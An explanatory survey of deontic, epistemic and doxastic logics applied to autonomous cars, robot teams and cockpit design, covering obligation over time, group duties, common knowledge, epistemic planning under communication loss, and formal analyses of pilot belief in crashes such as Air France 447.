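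Conditional duties also help with a weakness that Horty's ought shares with SDL. In both logics, if an agent ought to do two things together, it ought to do each. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) objects to this inference with the example of a medical team that ought to give an anaesthetic and make an incision. This should not imply an unqualified duty to make the incision, since the team might have failed to give the anaesthetic. When using Horty's logic, it is therefore sensible to check what the team ought to do given that the patient is awake.

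### Which "can" does "ought" imply?

In Horty's logic, "ought" implies "can" in the sense that some choice available to the agent guarantees the result. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) compares this reading with nine others. In the table, O_i p means "it ought to be the case for agent i that p".

| "Ought" implies | If O_i p, then |
|---|---|
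| Logical possibility | ¬O_i ¬p |
| Actual possibility | ∃p |
| Ability | ∃[i cstit: p] |
| Violability | ∃¬p |
| Refrainability | ∃[i cstit: ¬[i cstit: p]] |
| Opportunity | ∃p and ∃¬p |
| Ability and opportunity | ∃[i cstit: p] and ∃¬p |
| Control | ∃[i cstit: p] and ∃[i cstit: ¬p] |
| Normative possibility | O_i ∃p |
| Normative ability | O_i ∃[i cstit: p] |

These differences affect which duties a machine can have. The ability reading lets A have a duty to avoid a collision even on an empty road, where none can happen. The five readings from violability to control exclude such duties. But violability and refrainability, when used alone, allow duties that nobody could fulfil. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can* gives the example of a duty to create a lunar eclipse, which is very easy to violate.

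Ability with opportunity suits traffic better than control does, although it seems fair to hold agents only to what is fully in their power. In the merging example, A can guarantee that there is no collision, but not that there is one, so the control reading wrongly implies that A has no duty to avoid the crash. Under ability with opportunity, A does have this duty, because A can secure the safe outcome and the unsafe one is possible.

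A designer who accepts the ability reading must also accept the readings based on actual and logical possibility, but the normative ability reading is independent of all three. To include the readings that exclude empty duties, van Berkel and Lyon define stronger oughts, which add to O_i p the condition that p might be false or that the agent could ensure ¬p. They concede that this may look ad hoc, and it does build part of the conclusion into the definition.

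The ability reading also affects how investigators should assign blame. A car going too fast to stop has no duty at that moment to stop. Any breach came earlier, when the car could still have slowed down, so an investigator who checks only the last second before the crash will miss it.

### How duties change over time

It is natural to expect a duty to last until the agent has fulfilled it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of someone who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow and does not go today. Surely that person ought to go tomorrow. They tested several general patterns of this kind, and two that sound right turn out to be invalid:

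- O[i cstit: X p] → X O[i cstit: p]. If i ought to ensure that p holds at the next moment, then at the next moment i ought to ensure p.
- (O[i cstit: ◇p] ∧ ¬[i cstit: ◇p] ∧ X∃[i cstit: ◇p]) → X O[i cstit: ◇p]. If i ought to ensure that p eventually holds, does not do so now, and will still be able to at the next moment, then it ought to do so at the next moment.

One traffic case refutes both patterns. A can yield, which puts it behind B at the next moment, with a value of 8. If A merges instead, it ends up ahead of B and can either drive on, with a value of 5, or brake hard and drop back behind B, with a value of 2. Yielding dominates at the first moment, so A ought to see to it that it is behind B at the next moment. Suppose A merges anyway. At the next moment it is ahead of B and cannot be behind B at that instant, so it has no duty to be there, and the first pattern fails. A could still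 get behind B eventually by braking, but driving on is better, so it has no duty to do that either, and the second pattern fails.

The logic seems right about this case. After a bad merge, the safest course may be quite different from the one the car should have taken at first. In both patterns the trouble comes from an agent that has acted wrongly, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas obtain a valid pattern by excluding this. Let a* mean that the agent's current action is optimal. Then the following always holds:

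(O[i cstit: X p] ∧ a*) → X O[i cstit: p]

This pattern is of limited use because it passes on only duties that the agent's earlier action has already guaranteed will be met. If the agent acts optimally, its action guarantees that p holds at the next moment. When that moment comes, p is true on every history through it, so the agent has a duty to ensure p that it cannot break. The same is true of the valid pattern for "eventually".

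The duty to visit the relative tomorrow does follow in some models, but only those where, whenever the agent has missed the first chance and can still take the second, every optimal action involves taking it. Requiring this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Fallback duties therefore do not carry over automatically, and an engineer must choose values that make the fallback the best remaining action after each possible breach.

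Another way is to write the persistence into the rule itself. Rong and Ding mention a borrower who has set no date for repaying a loan and owes interest every year until it is repaid. This can be written with the "until" operator as O[i cstit: pay-interest] U repaid. The duty holds at each moment until repayment, whether or not the borrower has paid in earlier years.

### What a group ought to do

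The same four steps determine a group's duties. The group's joint choices replace the single agent's actions, and the choices of everyone outside the group serve as the background states. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a group duty to express the rule that somebody must get the right of way.

Under the earlier values, where a merge is worth 10, A and B together can select any of the four histories. Nobody is outside the group, so their only optimal joint choice is the history worth 10, and the group ought to see to it that A merges and B slows. But A has no duty to merge, because neither of its actions dominates the other, and B has no duty to slow, because keeping its speed is still better if A yields.

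In this theory, all the agents can do their individual duties at once because, as van Berkel and Lyon note, every agent has at least one ideal choice and, by independence, any combination of these choices can occur. But agents who all do their individual duties can still fail as a group. If A yields and B slows, for example, they break their joint duty even though neither breaks its own.

Telling each member to do its part in the best joint choice is not enough to repair this, because there may be more than one best joint choice. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each can steer to its own left or its own right. If both go left or both go right, they pass safely, which is worth 10. Otherwise they collide, which is worth 0. The group ought to avoid the collision, but drivers told only to do their part would not know which of the two best joint choices to follow. Neither direction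 dominates for either driver alone, so neither driver has a duty to steer in a particular direction.

Something other than the values has to break the tie. In *Collective Obligations, Group Plans and Individual Actions* (2017), Allard Tamminga and Hein Duijf study when a plan that a group's members design and publicly adopt successfully coordinates their actions. A rule to keep left coordinates all drivers in advance. Rong and Ding deliberately leave duties to coordinate out of their logic, arguing that the law assigns duties to individual agents, often regardless of what others do at the same time. This fits traffic law well, because "each driver keeps left" replaces the group duty with individual ones. It fits a team of rescue drones less well, because their operator may care only that one of them covers each area.

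A group can also bind itself by agreement. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) models such agreements with configurations, each made up of the participating agents' local states. A group is jointly committed to p in a configuration if all its members are present and p is true in every configuration where they have the same local states.

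Two agents can be jointly committed to something that neither is committed to alone. Suppose agents a and b both do their part in configuration X. Agent a's local state in X also occurs in a configuration where b does not do its part, so a alone is not committed to both parts getting done. The same holds for b, with the roles reversed. But in every configuration where both of these local states occur, both agents do their part, so the pair is jointly committed to this outcome.

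The model also distinguishes silence from refusal. In the main example, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party. If Carla replies that she cannot come, the three have a joint commitment that includes her staying away. If she does not reply, she will not attend either, but she has no commitment about it. Similarly, a team of drones should plan differently when one drone has declined a task than when it has lost contact.

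However, Cignarale and Rincon Galeana assume that agents keep their commitments. In their logic, a joint commitment to p implies p, which is the same property that made "always" unsuitable for expressing duties. A second version of the logic lets agents make, change and withdraw commitments, but handling agents that break their commitments is left to future work. The logic is therefore more useful for recording what a team has agreed than for judging a member that has broken the agreement.

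### Duties without values

Horty's method needs a value for every history. Van Berkel and Lyon object that moral problems mostly resist quantification, and that every available way of assigning values leads to its own puzzles. Their logic instead gives each agent a set of ideal histories at each moment, and O_i p is true if p holds on all of them. At least one of the agent's choices must be ideal, and no choice may mix ideal and non-ideal histories. Rong and Ding describe the same idea in terms of actions. At every stage, at least one of the agent's possible actions is labelled "allowed", and the agent ought to perform one of the allowed actions.

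*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) also doesn't use values. It uses the situation calculus, a language for describing how actions change the world, and treats an obligation as a fact that can vary from situation to situation. It uses acceptable situations where SDL uses acceptable worlds.

Van Berkel and Lyon prove that the same formulas about unconditional obligation are valid with ideal histories as with values and dominance. Values can reproduce a set of labels at a single moment if a history gets the value 1 when every agent acts as allowed, and 0 otherwise. If all the others comply, an allowed action leads to 1 and a forbidden one to 0. If someone else does not comply, both lead to 0. Allowed actions therefore strictly dominate forbidden ones and tie with each other.

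This trick does not work when values are assigned to whole histories. If a car has broken a rule, every history still open to it may have the value 0. All its choices then tie, so its only remaining duty is to ensure what is inevitable. Van Berkel and Lyon instead assign values to single points in time, and warn that two-valued scales cause problems once a logic includes time.

Reasoning is also easier to automate in models without values. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, give an algorithm that takes any formula of the logic of dominance ought and produces either a proof or a counterexample. An agent can use it to find out what its duties are in given circumstances, whether a planned action complies with them, and whether it can still fulfil all of them together. A counterexample helps explain the result by describing a situation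 in which the supposed duty fails. The method covers only a single moment and is unlikely to be fast enough for split-second decisions. Even without obligations, deciding formulas about several agents is NEXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases can take exponential time or longer.

The case for labels is strongest where a rule already exists. If the law requires a car on a slip road to yield, a designer can label yielding as A's only allowed action. The duty then remains even if the value assigned to a smooth merge later changes. The designer also does not have to assign a numerical value to a collision. But someone must supply a label for every action at every moment, including in situations that no rule-maker foresaw.

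Values give an answer in those situations too. They also fit machines that choose actions by maximising a numerical score. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas present Horty's logic as a way to interpret the behaviour of such machines, since people can use it to state in words what the machines ought to do given their scores. Values also still rank the options after a breach. If merging with a signal and merging without one are both labelled "forbidden", the labels don't distinguish them, but values of 4 and 0 do. A designer could combine the two methods by labelling the actions that the law settles, then using values to rank the forbidden actions and those the law leaves open.

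## What robots know about the world and each other

In Horty's logic, an agent's obligations depend on its actual situation, but a car or robot can act only on information from its sensors and memory. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, describes this limit precisely. Computer scientists began using it in the 1980s to design computer networks, and researchers now apply the same models to teams of robots.

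### Knowledge from local states

An interpreted system is a model of several agents in which each knows only what its own local state reveals. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, builds one from these parts:

- A global state is a snapshot of everything at one time. It contains a local state for each agent and one for the environment, which covers the rest, such as messages in transit.
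- A run is one complete course of events, with a global state for each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- A point is a particular time in a particular run.
- The system is the set of all runs that can occur, with a record of which basic statements are true at each point.

An agent's local state holds the information it can use to choose its actions, such as the contents of its memory. K_i p is true at a point if p is true at every point where agent i has the same local state.

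Suppose robot A's camera gives the reading "nothing there" both when a corridor is clear and when a glass door blocks it. If the system includes runs with glass doors, A does not know that the corridor is clear, even when it is. If the designer leaves those runs out, A does know it, although its camera and program are unchanged. In Moses's example, a bedside lamp's switch in the "on" position knows that the lamp is lit as long as no run contains a burnt-out bulb. The reliability of a proof that a robot knows its path is clear therefore depends on how completely the designer has listed what can go wrong.

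The designer must also decide what the agent remembers. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, compare local states that contain an agent's complete history with ones that contain only its current memory. An agent with only its current memory can forget, because two different pasts may leave it in the same state. Complete histories suit impossibility proofs, since no other choice gives the agent more knowledge.

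Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so K_i obeys the axioms of the logic S5:

- Truth: K_i p → p.
- Closure: if i knows p and knows that p implies q, then i knows q.
- Positive introspection: K_i p → K_i K_i p.
- Negative introspection: ¬K_i p → K_i ¬K_i p.

Every agent also knows p if p is true at every point of the system. The truth axiom separates knowledge from belief, which may be false. Negative introspection is the most doubtful axiom for real machines. A robot with a faulty sensor may wrongly believe it knows that the corridor is clear, so it does not know that it lacks this knowledge.

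### Knowing before acting

Moses proves that a robot that always obeys the safety rule "enter the corridor only if it is clear" enters only when it knows that the corridor is clear, even though the rule does not mention knowledge. The proof assumes that the robot's local state fully determines whether it enters, but assumes nothing about its sensors, timing or radio. If the robot entered without knowing that the corridor was clear, then by the definition of knowledge there would be another point where it had the same local state and the corridor was blocked. It would enter there too, breaking the rule.

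A safe robot sometimes has to refrain from actions that would have been harmless. In Moses's example, a cash machine may pay only customers with good credit. If it loses its connection to the bank, it can't check anyone's credit, so it has to turn away even a customer whose credit is excellent.

An agent can also learn from silence. Suppose several robots inspect the corridor at noon, any that finds an obstacle reports it at once, and every message arrives within two seconds. A robot that has heard nothing by two seconds past noon knows that none of the others found an obstacle. If the radio can lose messages, the robot can't conclude this from silence.

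When one agent's action must follow another's, the agents need to know about each other's knowledge. For example, if robot A may unlock an airlock only once the pressure has been equalised, and robot B may go through only after A has unlocked it, then B must know that A knew the pressure had been equalised. Moses proves this for chains of any length, provided that the first condition, once true, stays true and each agent remembers having acted.

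### Information a robot cannot use

The closure axiom and the rule about universal truths together imply that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a problem called logical omniscience. For example, a delivery robot that knows the positions of several thousand shelves also counts as knowing the shortest route past all of them, although computing that route may take far longer than the robot has.

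Halpern and Moses reply that an outside observer ascribes this kind of knowledge to an agent based on the information in its local state. The agent need not compute anything or be aware of what it knows. This keeps the logic simple, and the corridor proof still holds because a robot without the information cannot enter safely. But a robot that has the information may be unable to use it. Moses therefore says designers must both get the information to the agent and make sure the agent detects that it has it.

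Another reply is to count only explicit knowledge. Halpern and Moses mention a definition under which a processor knows p only if p appears in a designated part of its storage. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a related logic in which an agent explicitly knows p if p follows from its information and the agent is aware of p. Explicit knowledge is not closed under logical consequence, so the designer has to specify which conclusions the robot draws. For example, a robot may have stored "the door is shut" and "if the door is shut, the corridor is blocked" without knowing that the corridor is blocked.

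Knowledge can also be defined in terms of what an agent can compute. This definition is closest to what an engineer wants, but it means that a faster processor or a longer time limit can change which formulas are true, and few general laws still hold.

For a safety rule, a reasonable compromise is to keep the simple definition and give the robot a quick test that it passes only if it has the information. The test might check that the laser scanner has covered every part of the corridor floor within the last half second. The designer proves once that passing the test implies K_i clear, so the robot only has to run the test. The robot will sometimes stay out when one that could infer more from the same data would have entered.

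### What a group knows

Now put robot A at the west end of the corridor and robot B at the east end. Each can see only its own half, and nothing in the corridor moves. Halpern and Moses define several kinds of group knowledge, of which these matter most:

- Distributed knowledge, D p: someone with all the members' information would know p. If both halves are clear, A and B have distributed knowledge that the corridor is clear, although neither of them knows it.
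- Mutual knowledge, E p: every member knows p. A radios "my half is clear" and B replies "then the whole corridor is clear". Once both messages have arrived, both robots know that the corridor is clear.
- Common knowledge, C p: everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end. If the designer gives both robots the rule "eastbound goes first", and this is true in every run, the rule is common knowledge between them.

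After B's reply arrives, the robots still lack common knowledge that the corridor is clear. B cannot tell whether its reply got through, so B does not know that A knows. A can acknowledge the reply, but then A cannot tell whether the acknowledgement got through.

*Common knowledge revisited* points out that the definition of common knowledge seems to require each agent to learn infinitely many facts. Halpern and Moses give an equivalent condition that makes this less mysterious: C p holds if and only if everyone knows both p and C p. A group can gain common knowledge in a single step, but all its members must gain it at the same moment.

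Some tasks require common knowledge. Suppose two robots, A and B, must lift a sheet of glass at exactly the same time, or it breaks. A may lift only if B is lifting, so A must know that B is lifting. B may lift only if B knows that A is lifting, so A must also know that B knows this, and the argument repeats forever. Moses uses this argument to prove that agents who act simultaneously need common knowledge of every precondition of their actions.

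### Why unreliable messages are not enough

Jim Gray's coordinated attack problem shows how hard common knowledge is to reach. Two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They have no prior plan and can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

Halpern and Moses prove that two generals who must attack together cannot coordinate by exchanging messages if the messenger might not arrive. Suppose some procedure leads to an attack after the messenger has delivered k messages. The general who sent the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had been lost. Because the generals only attack together, the other general would also attack without receiving it, so k − 1 messages are enough. Repeating the argument shows that they would attack even if no messages were delivered, which is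 impossible because a general who has received no message does not know of any plan to attack.

The same reasoning proves a general theorem that when any message may be lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have become so with no messages delivered. Two robots that share an exact clock can still lift the glass together at noon if their designer programs them to, because the plan is common knowledge from the start. But they cannot agree on a new time over unreliable radio.

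Guaranteed delivery does not solve the problem if the delay is uncertain. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, messages from R2 reach D2 either at once or after ε seconds. R2 must wait ε seconds before it knows that D2 has the message, and each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, so the robots never reach common knowledge. If every message took exactly ε seconds, or carried the time from a shared clock, they would have common knowledge after ε seconds. Real clocks and networks are always slightly imprecise, so strictly speaking, no new fact ever becomes common knowledge.

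Most tasks can tolerate something weaker than common knowledge. If a broadcast reaches every robot within the same window of ε seconds, the robots gain ε-common knowledge that someone sent it, which is enough for actions that may be up to ε seconds apart. The engineer then needs to find out how much delay between the robots' actions the glass can withstand. Over an unreliable channel, the generals can make it very likely that if one attacks, the other does too, but they cannot guarantee that the other will ever attack.

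Many safety rules do not require robots to act simultaneously. For example, a designer can keep two robots from meeting in a narrow corridor by creating a single electronic permit. Only the robot holding the permit may enter, and once it sends the permit to the other robot, it stays out until the permit comes back. If the permit is lost in transmission, both robots wait forever but never collide.

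### Exploring, guarding and meeting

Robots, unlike computer networks, have bodies that move and obey physical laws. *Knowledge in multi-robot systems* (Cignarale, Felber and Hummes Flores, 2025) connects the two subjects by splitting each robot's state into a physical part, which changes continuously according to differential equations, and a memory, which changes in steps. Each robot repeatedly looks around, computes a new memory state and moves, and it can display information to the others with coloured lights. A robot cannot distinguish two points if its memory is the same at both, so the model yields an interpreted system.

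The translation assumes that every run of the simplified, step-by-step model is physically possible. Impossible runs can only reduce what the robots know in the model, so the model may understate their knowledge but cannot overstate it. Leaving out a possible run would be much worse, because the model could then overstate what the robots know.

In the exploration task, the robots must together observe a whole bounded region. Cignarale and colleagues distinguish three ways to finish. The robots may have distributed knowledge that they have explored everything, each robot may know it, or each may also know that all the others will eventually know it. The robots achieve the first if each part of the region is eventually explored by some robot, because a finite number of parts covers the whole. For the other two, it is enough that every robot can see all the others' lights, constantly displays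 the largest area it knows to be explored, and never crashes. These assumptions are generous, and Cignarale and colleagues call this type of robot very strong. They also prove the result for other kinds of communication, but only by assuming that all robots eventually learn whatever one learns.

A place counts as "explored" here once a robot has observed it, and it stays explored forever. "Explored" is therefore the wrong condition for entering a corridor, because an obstacle may have appeared since the observation.

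Robots can detect a moving intruder without watching every place all the time. It is enough that they observe each place x at some time f(x), where f is continuous, so that neighbouring places are observed at neighbouring times. If an intruder follows a continuous path α(t), then f(α(t)) is a continuous function from the period of the watch to itself, so it must have a fixed point, a time t at which f(α(t)) = t. At that moment a robot is observing the place where the intruder is. For example, a robot that sweeps a corridor steadily from one end to the other will meet anyone who is inside throughout the sweep. The proof does not cover an intruder who enters behind the robot, and a single jump in f may let an intruder escape detection.

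In approximate gathering, all the robots must end up in the same meeting area and stay there. They may change their choice of area a finite number of times, and they never have to know that they have finished. If they all start in the same area, they must finish there. Cignarale and colleagues prove that robots can do this if they can solve stabilising agreement, in which agents eventually settle on one value and choose only values that they know some agent started with. Because the robots need not arrive or decide simultaneously, the task does not require common knowledge.

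These results are proofs, with no experiments. *A categorical and logical framework for iterated protocols* (Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues, 2025) develops a related logic of time and knowledge for agents that communicate in rounds, and applies it to fault-tolerant networks and mobile robots.

### How a message changes what robots know

An interpreted system includes every possible run from the outset. Dynamic epistemic logic instead starts with what the agents know now and computes how each event changes that knowledge. Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki developed the logic's central operation, the product update, in the late 1990s.

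Suppose robot A has inspected the whole corridor and B has not. There are two worlds, "clear" and "blocked", which A can tell apart and B cannot. A radios B if and only if the corridor is clear, and the radio may fail. Two events are possible:

- The message arrives. This has a precondition, which is that the corridor is clear.
- B hears nothing, because the radio failed or A sent no message. This can happen in either world.

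B can tell these events apart, but A cannot. The product update pairs each world with each event whose precondition holds there. An agent confuses two of the resulting pairs if it can distinguish neither their worlds nor their events. Three pairs remain:

| New world | A knows it is clear | B knows it is clear | A knows that B knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, message arrives | yes | yes | no |
| Clear, B hears nothing | yes | no | no |
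| Blocked, B hears nothing | no | no | no |

When the message arrives, A still cannot rule out the second row, where B does not know the corridor is clear. The generals face the same problem after one message. If A could make a perfectly public announcement, there would be only one event. The update would delete the blocked world and make it common knowledge that the corridor is clear.

### Planning with broken communication

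Epistemic planning searches for actions that reach a goal, taking into account how each action changes what the agents know and believe. *Epistemic Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Systems* (Bramblett and Bezzo, 2023) applies it to drones and ground vehicles that lose contact while searching for tasks. Each robot keeps three predictions of where every teammate might be, one assuming full speed and the others assuming speeds 40% and 80% slower. It also tracks its teammates' predictions about it. A robot that develops a fault follows one of the slower predictions so the others can find it. If a drone does not find a teammate at the first predicted place, it updates its belief and tries the next.

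Bramblett and Bezzo simulated teams of two, three, five and eight robots in 15 random environments, each 50 metres square, with a radio range of 10 metres. They compared their method with a team that always stayed in radio range and with an ideal team whose radios reached everywhere. The average mission times were:

| | No faults | One fault | Two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal radio | 28.0 s | 30.4 s | 32.9 s |
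| Epistemic planning | 40.2 s | 48.6 s | 53.1 s |
| Staying in range | 113.4 s | 156.8 s | 179.3 s |

Robots using epistemic planning took about a third as long as robots that stayed together, but 44% to 61% longer than the ideal. The test conditions were favourable, because every simulated fault made the robot follow one of the slower courses its teammates had already predicted. The method worked as intended in a laboratory trial with a small drone and ground robots in a space of 4 by 5.5 metres.

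Bramblett, Miloradović and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Online Epistemic Replanning of Multi-Robot Missions*, studied more severe faults, in which robots stop completely. The robots start with a shared plan for visiting known locations. This plan may take up to 30% longer than the fastest one so that robots meet more often on the way. A robot that finds a teammate missing can warn the others, divide up the remaining tasks, and search back along the missing robot's route. In simulations with two to five robots and 10 to 50 tasks, this approach outperformed one in which robots followed the fastest plan and began searching only when a teammate failed to arrive at the end. The advantage was larger with two faults than with one, but it shrank as teams grew because the whole team met less often. In a laboratory test with three small drones, one drone found two missing teammates and replanned the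 remaining tasks.

Both papers measure how quickly a team finishes. They are good evidence that tracking beliefs saves time when radios fail, but they do not test whether it prevents accidents.

Later work removes the radio altogether. In *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo, 2025), robots watch each other move and estimate who is heading for which task. Each robot also considers how its movements look to the others, and moves to make its intention obvious. These robots outperformed ones that reasoned only from their own point of view. Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo argue that considering other viewpoints also makes estimates more reliable, because errors average out. That seems optimistic, because a robot reconstructs the other viewpoints from its own sensor data, and one bad reading can distort them all. The method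 also yields only probabilities, which do not satisfy a rule that requires a robot to know something.

In *Iterative Motion Planning in Multi-agent Systems with Opportunistic Communication under Disturbance*, Thelasingha, Julius and colleagues (2025) establish conditions under which robots that communicate only when they get the chance can keep their plans synchronised and feasible, and can still complete their task if they can recover from disturbances. The team tested these conditions on a task shared between a drone and a ground vehicle.

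## When a car or a pilot believes something false

By the truth axiom, a car cannot know that the road is clear if it is not. But the car can act only on what its sensors report. Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning*, give the example of a car planning to change lanes while another approaches from behind. Its radar indicates that the other car is fast, but its lidar, a laser-based sensor, indicates that it is slow. At least one reading is wrong, and the car must still decide what to do. To describe such a car, we need an operator for belief.

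### Belief without truth

B_i p is true at a world if p is true at every world that agent i considers possible there. The actual world need not be one of them, so B_i p does not imply p. The usual logic of belief is KD45, which keeps the closure and introspection axioms of S5, with B_i in place of K_i. It replaces the truth axiom with a consistency axiom, B_i p → ¬B_i ¬p, as SDL does for obligation. An agent can therefore be wrong about the world, but it cannot believe both p and ¬p, and it is never wrong about its own beliefs.

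The car therefore cannot believe both of its sensors. Damm and colleagues sort its evidence into the largest sets that contain no contradiction, and each set describes some possible worlds. The car then looks for a strategy that succeeds in all of them. Staying in its lane until the other car has passed works at either speed. But if it wants to pull out behind a fast car and ahead of a slow one, no strategy works at both speeds. It can then ask the other car for its speed and, if it trusts the answer more than its own sensors, discard the worlds that conflict with the answer. The resulting plan succeeds in every world the car still considers possible, but it may fail on the road if the answer was wrong.

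### From an unsafe action to a missing fact

A pilot's beliefs are harder to inspect than a car's, but the pilot's actions are evidence of them. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach, 2017) develops Dynamic Agent Safety Logic to infer from an unsafe control input what the pilot did not know. The logic extends dynamic epistemic logic by giving each action two preconditions. The ordinary precondition makes the action possible, and the safety precondition, pre_s(a), makes it safe. Separate operators describe what holds after an agent performs an action and what holds after the agent performs it safely.

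Five axioms link these ideas:

- If i knows p, then i believes p.
- If i believes p, then i believes that i knows p.
- If i believes p, then i knows that i believes p.
- Whatever always results from an action also results from performing it safely.
- If i performs action a, then i believes that a is safe, so B_i pre_s(a) is true.

Knowledge keeps the truth and closure axioms but not negative introspection, which would make false beliefs impossible. Suppose a pilot believes p. He then believes that he knows p, so by consistency he does not believe that he doesn't know it. Since knowledge implies belief, he also does not know that he doesn't know it. With negative introspection, it would follow that he knows p, and therefore that p is true.

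Now suppose that a pilot performs an action whose safety precondition is false. The argument runs as follows:

1. The pilot believes that the safety precondition holds, by the last of the five axioms.
2. He does not know that it holds, because it is false.
3. He believes that he knows it holds.
4. He therefore does not know that he doesn't know it.

Ahrenbach proved this with Coq, a program that checks proofs, and derived two possible requirements for cockpits. The stronger one requires that whenever a safety precondition is false, the pilot knows it is false. The weaker one requires that the pilot at least knows that he doesn't know it to be true. This is enough to prevent the unsafe action, because by step 4 a pilot who performs that action lacks this knowledge. A cockpit could therefore meet the weaker requirement by warning that the airspeed is unreliable, even if it cannot display the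 correct speed.

The accident proofs depend on the axiom that pilots do only what they believe to be safe. This excludes pilots who panic, whose hand slips or who knowingly take a risk. Ahrenbach also states the axiom for every result of an action, which is too strong. If pulling the nose up leads to a stall, the general version implies that the pilot believes he can pull up safely and stall. The proofs need only the narrower version given above.

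### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. According to the French investigators' report, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from "normal law", in which software protects against a stall, to "alternate law", which lacked this protection. The pilot flying raised the nose and the aircraft climbed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began, but the crew did not respond effectively. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four minutes later.

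Ahrenbach models the moment when the pilot pulled the nose up hard. The aircraft is in alternate law, and the left and standby instruments show a very low speed. The flight recorder did not store the right instrument's reading, so Ahrenbach assumes it showed cruising speed. The action's safety precondition is that the aircraft is in normal law and all the instruments show cruising speed. This is false, and Ahrenbach concludes that the pilot believed it and was unaware that he did not know it. Ahrenbach writes that the "only explanation" for the inputs is that the pilot thought the aircraft was in normal law.

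BEA says only that he was possibly not fully aware of the change and what it implied. It also considers that he may have feared he was flying too fast, mistaking the noise and vibration for signs of excessive speed. The flight director, a display that guides the pilot's inputs, at times showed a nose-up command. He may also have doubted the stall warning, as crews in earlier incidents had.

The formal account fits some of this evidence badly. A pilot who fears flying too fast does not believe that the aircraft is at normal cruising speed. BEA also finds that both co-pilots had identified the loss of speed information, so at least from then on, the pilot flying cannot have believed that all the instruments agreed. An analyst could choose a different safety precondition, but then the belief attributed to the pilot would depend on the analyst's choice.

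The other co-pilot had called out the switch to alternate law. If the pilot flying heard this but did not realise that the aircraft could now stall, the logic cannot represent his mistake as a failure to draw a conclusion, because by closure anyone who believes that the aircraft is in alternate law and that alternate law does not prevent stalls also believes that nothing prevents a stall.

The formal account is therefore weak evidence about what the pilot was thinking, but it adds a precise requirement for the cockpit. BEA found that none of the messages on the monitoring display helped the crew identify the airspeed problem, so the cockpit did not reliably meet even the weaker requirement. Ahrenbach also proposes a monitor that would infer during the flight which readings a pilot has missed, and would dim less important information until the pilot corrects the unsafe input. The monitor could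 have detected the change of control law on Air France 447 because the flight computers made that change. Ahrenbach was still building a prototype in 2017.

The same argument applies to two other crashes in the paper. In 1992, the captain of Copa Airlines flight 201 rolled hard right because a faulty instrument showed a bank to the left. In 2013, the pilot of Asiana Airlines flight 214 lowered the nose after an automatic thrust protection had switched off. The logic derives the same kind of conclusion from any unsafe action, and the details of each crash come from the investigators.

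### A car that misjudges another car's speed

Engineers can design a car's beliefs in advance. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, shows how to test whether a car can form beliefs that are good enough for its goals. The test uses four main ingredients:

- The ground truth is a finite model of the world in which the car will operate, including the ways its sensors go wrong.
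- The observations are the facts that the car can sense, and they may be misleading.
- The knowledge base contains statements that the car treats as certain, which come from its engineers or from trusted sources such as traffic control. Despite the name, they may be false.
- The belief formation function takes the observations so far and the current knowledge base, and returns a belief. A belief is a set of "alternative realities", each with its own past, present and possible futures. None of them has to match the ground truth.

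In Rakow's example, car A's goal is to turn left across the lane of an oncoming car B. The road is divided into numbered positions, and A can turn only at position 2. Avoiding a collision has priority over making the turn.

| | Car A | Car B if slow | Car B if fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| After one step | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| After two steps, if A turns | 2, in B's lane | 2 (collision) | 1 (already past) |

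A should therefore turn if B is fast and drive straight if B is slow. A cannot sense B's speed or position, but its knowledge base contains the rule that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. A's camera swaps the two colours when the cars are two or more positions apart.

Suppose B is slow and blue. A first sees B as red, so it believes B is fast and plans to turn. This false belief does no harm yet, because A should move forward one step in either case. The cars are then only one position apart, so the camera shows blue. A corrects its belief and drives straight on.

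Rakow calls a system autonomous-decisive if it meets two conditions. First, whatever it believes, it takes an action that belongs to a best strategy in every reality it considers possible. Second, its results in the ground truth are at least as good as those of any strategy based on the same observations. An algorithm can decide whether a belief formation function that satisfies both conditions exists, and construct one if it does. The algorithm finds the actions each possible belief would justify, then removes from the ground truth any action that no permitted belief justifies. It searches what is left for a strategy that achieves the goals, and assigns each situation a belief that justifies the chosen action.

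If the camera always swaps the colours and A always trusts it, A will turn in front of a slow car. An engineer could fix this by programming A to turn exactly when it believes turning would cause a crash. A would then act correctly but still fail the first condition, so Rakow would call it automatic rather than autonomous. A also fails if it cannot tell whether it started at position 1 or 2, because whether it should turn may depend on where it started.

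### Which information the car needs

An engineer can use the same test to find which sensors a car can do without. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, calls a combination of knowledge, observations and possible beliefs "weakly relevant" if it lets the car do as well as it would if it knew the ground truth, and if removing anything from the combination would make this impossible. The relevance is "weak" because several combinations may meet these conditions.

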